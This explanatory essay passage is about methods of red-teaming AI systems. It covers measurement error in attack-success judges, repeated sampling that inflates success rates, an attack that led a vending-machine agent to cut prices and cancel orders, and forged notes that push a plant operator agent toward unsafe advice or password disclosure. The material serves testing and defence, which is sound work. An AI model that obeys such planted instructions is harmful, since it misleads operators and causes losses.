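Here t is the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, and f is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of all attacks succeed against each of two models, and the judge classifies 80 per cent of each model's replies correctly. The judge's verdicts nevertheless give success rates of 46 per cent for the first model and 60 per cent for the second. These figures imply that t is 0.76 and f is 0.16 for the first model, while t is 0.90 and f is 0.30 for the second.

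If experts grade a sample of replies from each model, the team can estimate t and f and correct the result:

$$\alpha = \frac{m-f}{t-f}$$

For the first model this gives (0.46 - 0.16)/(0.76 - 0.16) = 0.5, and for the second (0.60 - 0.30)/(0.90 - 0.30) = 0.5.

The number of attempts can distort a comparison just as badly. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported success rates of 89 per cent for one attack method and 31 per cent for another. The first method had 392 responses per request to choose from, and the second had one. If each response has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 1 - 0.99³⁹², or about 98 per cent.

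In one study, researchers sent unmodified requests to an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each with randomness set high. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one of the 50 replies counted as a successful attack. An earlier study had reported 88 per cent for the best of 17 sophisticated attacks on the same model, though with a slightly different judge. A red team that tests an elaborate forged note should therefore also send a plain one just as many times.

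### Where the contrast weakens

A physical limit makes failure easier to judge only if the simulator is right. The formula for an inaccurate judge also applies to a simulator. Suppose that 2 per cent of scenarios would flood the real tank, and that the twin misses half of these floods and wrongly predicts a flood in 1 per cent of the safe scenarios. It then reports a flood rate of 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98, or about 2 per cent. This total is nearly correct, even though half of the real floods are missing and about half of the reported ones would never happen. The team needs trials on the plant to find these errors, and those cost far more than asking an expert to read some chatbot replies.

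Software agents can also fail in ways that a program can check. OpenAI used GPT-Red against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red first practised on a simulated agent that closely resembled the real one, then used its attacks on the real agent. It made the agent cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The attacks' success was visible in the prices and orders, so nobody had to judge the wording of a reply. This is close to attacking an operator agent through a twin, except that a live trial with a vending machine risks only losing some stock and annoying a customer.

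A generative twin can also fail without any change in the simulated plant. Suppose a forged note leads the tank's operator agent to write, "The sensor reads high, so you can safely keep filling." The agent has sent no command, so the simulated level won't change unless the test includes someone who follows the advice. Somebody who knows the plant has to judge whether the advice would mislead an operator. An agent could also reveal the controller's password without changing anything in the simulated plant.

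A twin with a language-model operator therefore needs both kinds of test. A program can check the plant's state after every command, and an engineer can grade a sample of the agent's messages. A model judge can help grade the rest once the team has measured its errors.

### The criticism of AI red-teaming

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming has lost much of its original purpose, which was to make a group question its own plans. They say developers now mostly look for flaws in models they have already built. Developers also lack agreed rules on what an exercise should cover or how to assess it, so exercises can end up being done for show and do little to reduce risk. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) similarly finds that the practice lacks a coherent theoretical foundation.

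Majumdar and colleagues propose red-teaming the whole system at seven stages, from the first idea to retirement, as well as testing the model. At the first stage, the team should ask whether the problem needs AI at all. For the tank, a fixed switch-off level of 2 metres already works in normal use, so an operator agent has to bring enough benefit to justify giving attackers another way in. People testing only the finished model would never ask whether it does.

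Sinha and colleagues largely accept the criticism and propose treating AI red-teaming as a branch of cybersecurity. They cite a review in which none of the 99 papers on AI red teams reported planning the exercise with its host or scanning for ordinary software flaws, and none of the 69 papers on cybersecurity red teams reported attacking an AI component. Published papers may not reflect what working teams do, however. Microsoft's team, for example, did find the FFmpeg flaw.

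Their remedy includes rules of engagement, which are a written agreement on scope, threat model and legal protection. The host promises to let the team publish its findings after a grace period, and the team promises to stay within the agreed limits. Others object that AI differs too much from ordinary software for cybersecurity's rules to apply, and want separate centres for reporting AI flaws. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest route, whether through the model or the software around it. But Majumdar and colleagues, who also want to borrow from cybersecurity, concede that its methods may not transfer fully to systems that behave unpredictably.

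Chouldechova and colleagues resolve part of the dispute by distinguishing between showing that a failure is possible and comparing success rates to decide which model is safer. Showing that a failure is possible takes one convincing example, which a loose method can find, but comparing models requires precise definitions. For example, one confirmed flood justifies fixing the tank's controller, but it doesn't show which of two operator agents the owner should buy.

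The criticism still partly applies to industrial practice. A team that starts with a 3-metre limit and traces the data back to the sensor has defined both the system and the failure. But some of the research that industrial teams rely on is just as focused on the model. Roy and colleagues attacked surrogates without including a controller or operator that could cause damage by acting on a wrong prediction. Lee and colleagues counted the loss of a safety function as failure, which is much closer to the harm, but they used a simplified plant. No plant owner appears to have published an account of red-teaming a generative twin that is as detailed as Microsoft's account of its own red-teaming, so it is unclear how companies work in practice.

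### What each practice could take from the other

Industrial teams could attack repeatedly, as automated attackers do, and report success after one attempt and after many. They could also test honest mistakes, such as a level typed in the wrong unit, alongside deliberate attacks. A water company can't safely invite 23,000 strangers to attack a faithful copy of its plant, because they would learn how the plant works. It could instead sponsor a public contest on an invented plant that uses the same type of operator agent, then try the successful attacks on its own twin in private.

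Chatbot developers could define more failures by their consequences. For an agent that handles email, "a customer's address left the company" is a clearer failure condition than "the agent seemed to obey the attacker". They could also record how much access each attack needed, since an attack that works from any incoming email is more urgent than one that requires an employee's account. Putting a simple safety device outside the main controller, as engineers often do, would also help. For example, the vending machine's agent could still negotiate prices while ordinary software blocked any sale below cost.
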